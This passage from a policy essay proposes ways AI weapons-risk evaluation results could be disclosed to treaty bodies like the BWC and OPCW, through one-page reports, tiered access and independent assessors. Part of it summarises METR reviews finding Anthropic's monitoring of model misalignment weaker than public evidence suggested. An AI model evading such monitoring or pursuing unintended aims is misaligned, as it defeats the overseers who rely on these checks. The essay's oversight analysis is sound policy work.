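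The Frontier Model Forum suggests compromises for both. A report should include one example question with any hazardous detail, such as the name of the virus, removed. It might also give the number of hours testers spent improving the model's performance, or include a general statement that the model could use tools, without describing the technique. Some of the experts the forum drew on wanted these methods published in full, but not enough of the others agreed.

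STREAM would not fully fit the Amazon study, which was an uplift trial and not a benchmark. A version for treaty bodies would need to cover both, and would have to be much shorter. One page could give the following:

- the model, its date and whether the public can use it
- the purpose of the test and the decision it was meant to inform
- who took part and what the comparison group could use
- the result, with its range of uncertainty
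- what the testers have withheld, and why.

A test's purpose is easy to overlook. In the Government of Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's institute first asks evaluators to state the intent of a test and the contexts it is meant to inform. Amazon's test was meant to guide a release decision, so a delegate who quoted it, even accurately, as evidence about a product already on sale would be misusing it.

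Governments could agree on such a page before they had any awkward results to report. Bucknall and colleagues mention a useful precedent, the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly over each other's territory with certified cameras and other sensors. Members agreed on the sensors' resolution in advance, so each knew roughly what the others would see. A standard page would similarly fix how much detail everyone could expect, whatever the result.

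### Tiered access

The Frontier Model Forum's March 2025 scheme has three tiers of information: public, shared within trusted networks, and private. Members of a trusted network could receive fully specified threat models, detailed methods and a close analysis of the results. A model's specific weaknesses would go only to those who need to act on them, such as the developer and national security agencies. The forum would keep the detailed methods of uplift studies out of public view. Amazon belongs to the forum but still published a good deal about its study design, so companies can choose to share more than the scheme suggests.

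The forum's list of trusted recipients includes government agencies, researchers, other developers and vendors, but does not mention international organisations. Adding the OPCW would pose little risk to the companies, because the OPCW's staff already handle trade secrets from the chemical industry. Companies would have much stronger reasons to refuse to add the ISU.

A speaker at the Indian summit proposed a broader arrangement, in which institutes would assess high-risk tools before release and share the results across a network of vetted people, with tiers of confidentiality, instead of each state keeping its own. The institutes would be linked in some way to the BWC or the World Health Organization. The speaker acknowledged that no such link exists yet and that the work would need a large investment from governments. The proposal leaves open who would do the vetting. If each government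 vetted its own people, lax vetting by one would put the shared results at risk, but many governments would stay out if a single government vetted everyone.

Tiers have another weakness when the disclosure rules depend on the result. The forum reports that some experts want more openness when a developer argues that its model lacks a dangerous ability. If the model does have the ability, researchers may publish only the overall level of risk. Each choice is reasonable on its own, but attackers who notice the pattern can infer from a short report that the model is worth trying. Delegates can draw the same conclusion and may then ask questions that nobody is allowed to answer.

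Testers could avoid this by deciding what they will publish before they run the test, just as Gupta and colleagues recommend setting the criteria for uplift in advance. The reports would then be the same length whatever the result, unless a finding was too specific to publish responsibly. Companies might resist because they would lose the chance to publish a reassuring result in full.

### Independent assessors and redaction

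If delegates cannot read the evidence, someone else can read it for them. METR, a California non-profit that tests advanced AI models, has done this with reports from Anthropic. Its reviews show how much readers' judgement can depend on material withheld from them, though the reviews did not concern weapons.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing unintended aims. They read the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was still that the risk was low in July 2026, but they based this mainly on the limits of the models' abilities,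 not on the safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

The withheld examples mattered because they affected how long the reassurance would last. If the risk is low because the safeguards work, it may stay low when a better model arrives, but if it is low because the model lacks a dangerous capability, the next model may have it. A BWC delegate who hears that a model poses little biological risk should ask which explanation applies, and only someone who has seen the detailed results can answer.

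Anthropic could have vetoed that review or deleted any part of it. It did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's checks. A sceptical delegate would still have reason to discount a favourable review that the company could have suppressed. Under terms it announced in October 2026, Anthropic cannot veto reports by the METR staff it has given closer access, but it can require narrow redactions.

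Even a right to redact can let a developer remove important evidence from a review. In METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could delete non-public information, and METR could tell readers that Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended on the deleted material. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic deleted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the details could help other developers speed up their work. METR recorded this explanation without endorsing it, and said that readers had to rely on its judgement much more than was ideal.

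One comparison from that review shows what a delegate who receives only a headline could miss. Anthropic's public report said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Brinsa writes, the company's central estimate was just under two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public sentence was defensible, but "about two" would have told readers more. A developer could similarly report that its model was "below the threshold" on a weapons test when it had missed the threshold by half a percentage point.

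For weapons tests, SecureBio is a more natural choice of assessor than METR. It has assessed several models for biological risks before release, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and has published reports independently of the developers. Such an assessor could read the Amazon study's stage-by-stage results and a sample of transcripts, then write one page for delegates. In it, the assessor would say whether the public summary was fair, whether the model had failed or refused, and whether any withheld material would change the conclusion. The developer could delete hazardous details and real trade secrets but could not veto the page, and the assessor could disclose every deletion that mattered.

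In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) objects to relying too much on such arrangements. She argues that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgements, and that talk of auditing is premature when companies do not yet make structured claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. She is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, where the science is very young. Her objection is weaker for weapons tests like Amazon's, where the researchers set criteria in advance and a reviewer can check whether the criteria were met. It still applies to the question delegates care about most, whether a higher score on a written plan means a more dangerous person.

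Delegates would also have to trust the assessor. As with briefings, two assessors from countries that are not allies would be more convincing than one. For a chemical test, the OPCW's Director-General could choose them. This could work for information hazards and commercial secrets if the developer agreed. It would fail for state secrets, because no government is likely to give a rival's expert access to classified questions.

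Each assessor is also another place the records could leak from. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave them paid access to public models. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but it called the incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. Assessors of weapons tests would reduce this risk by reading the transcripts at the institute and keeping no copies.
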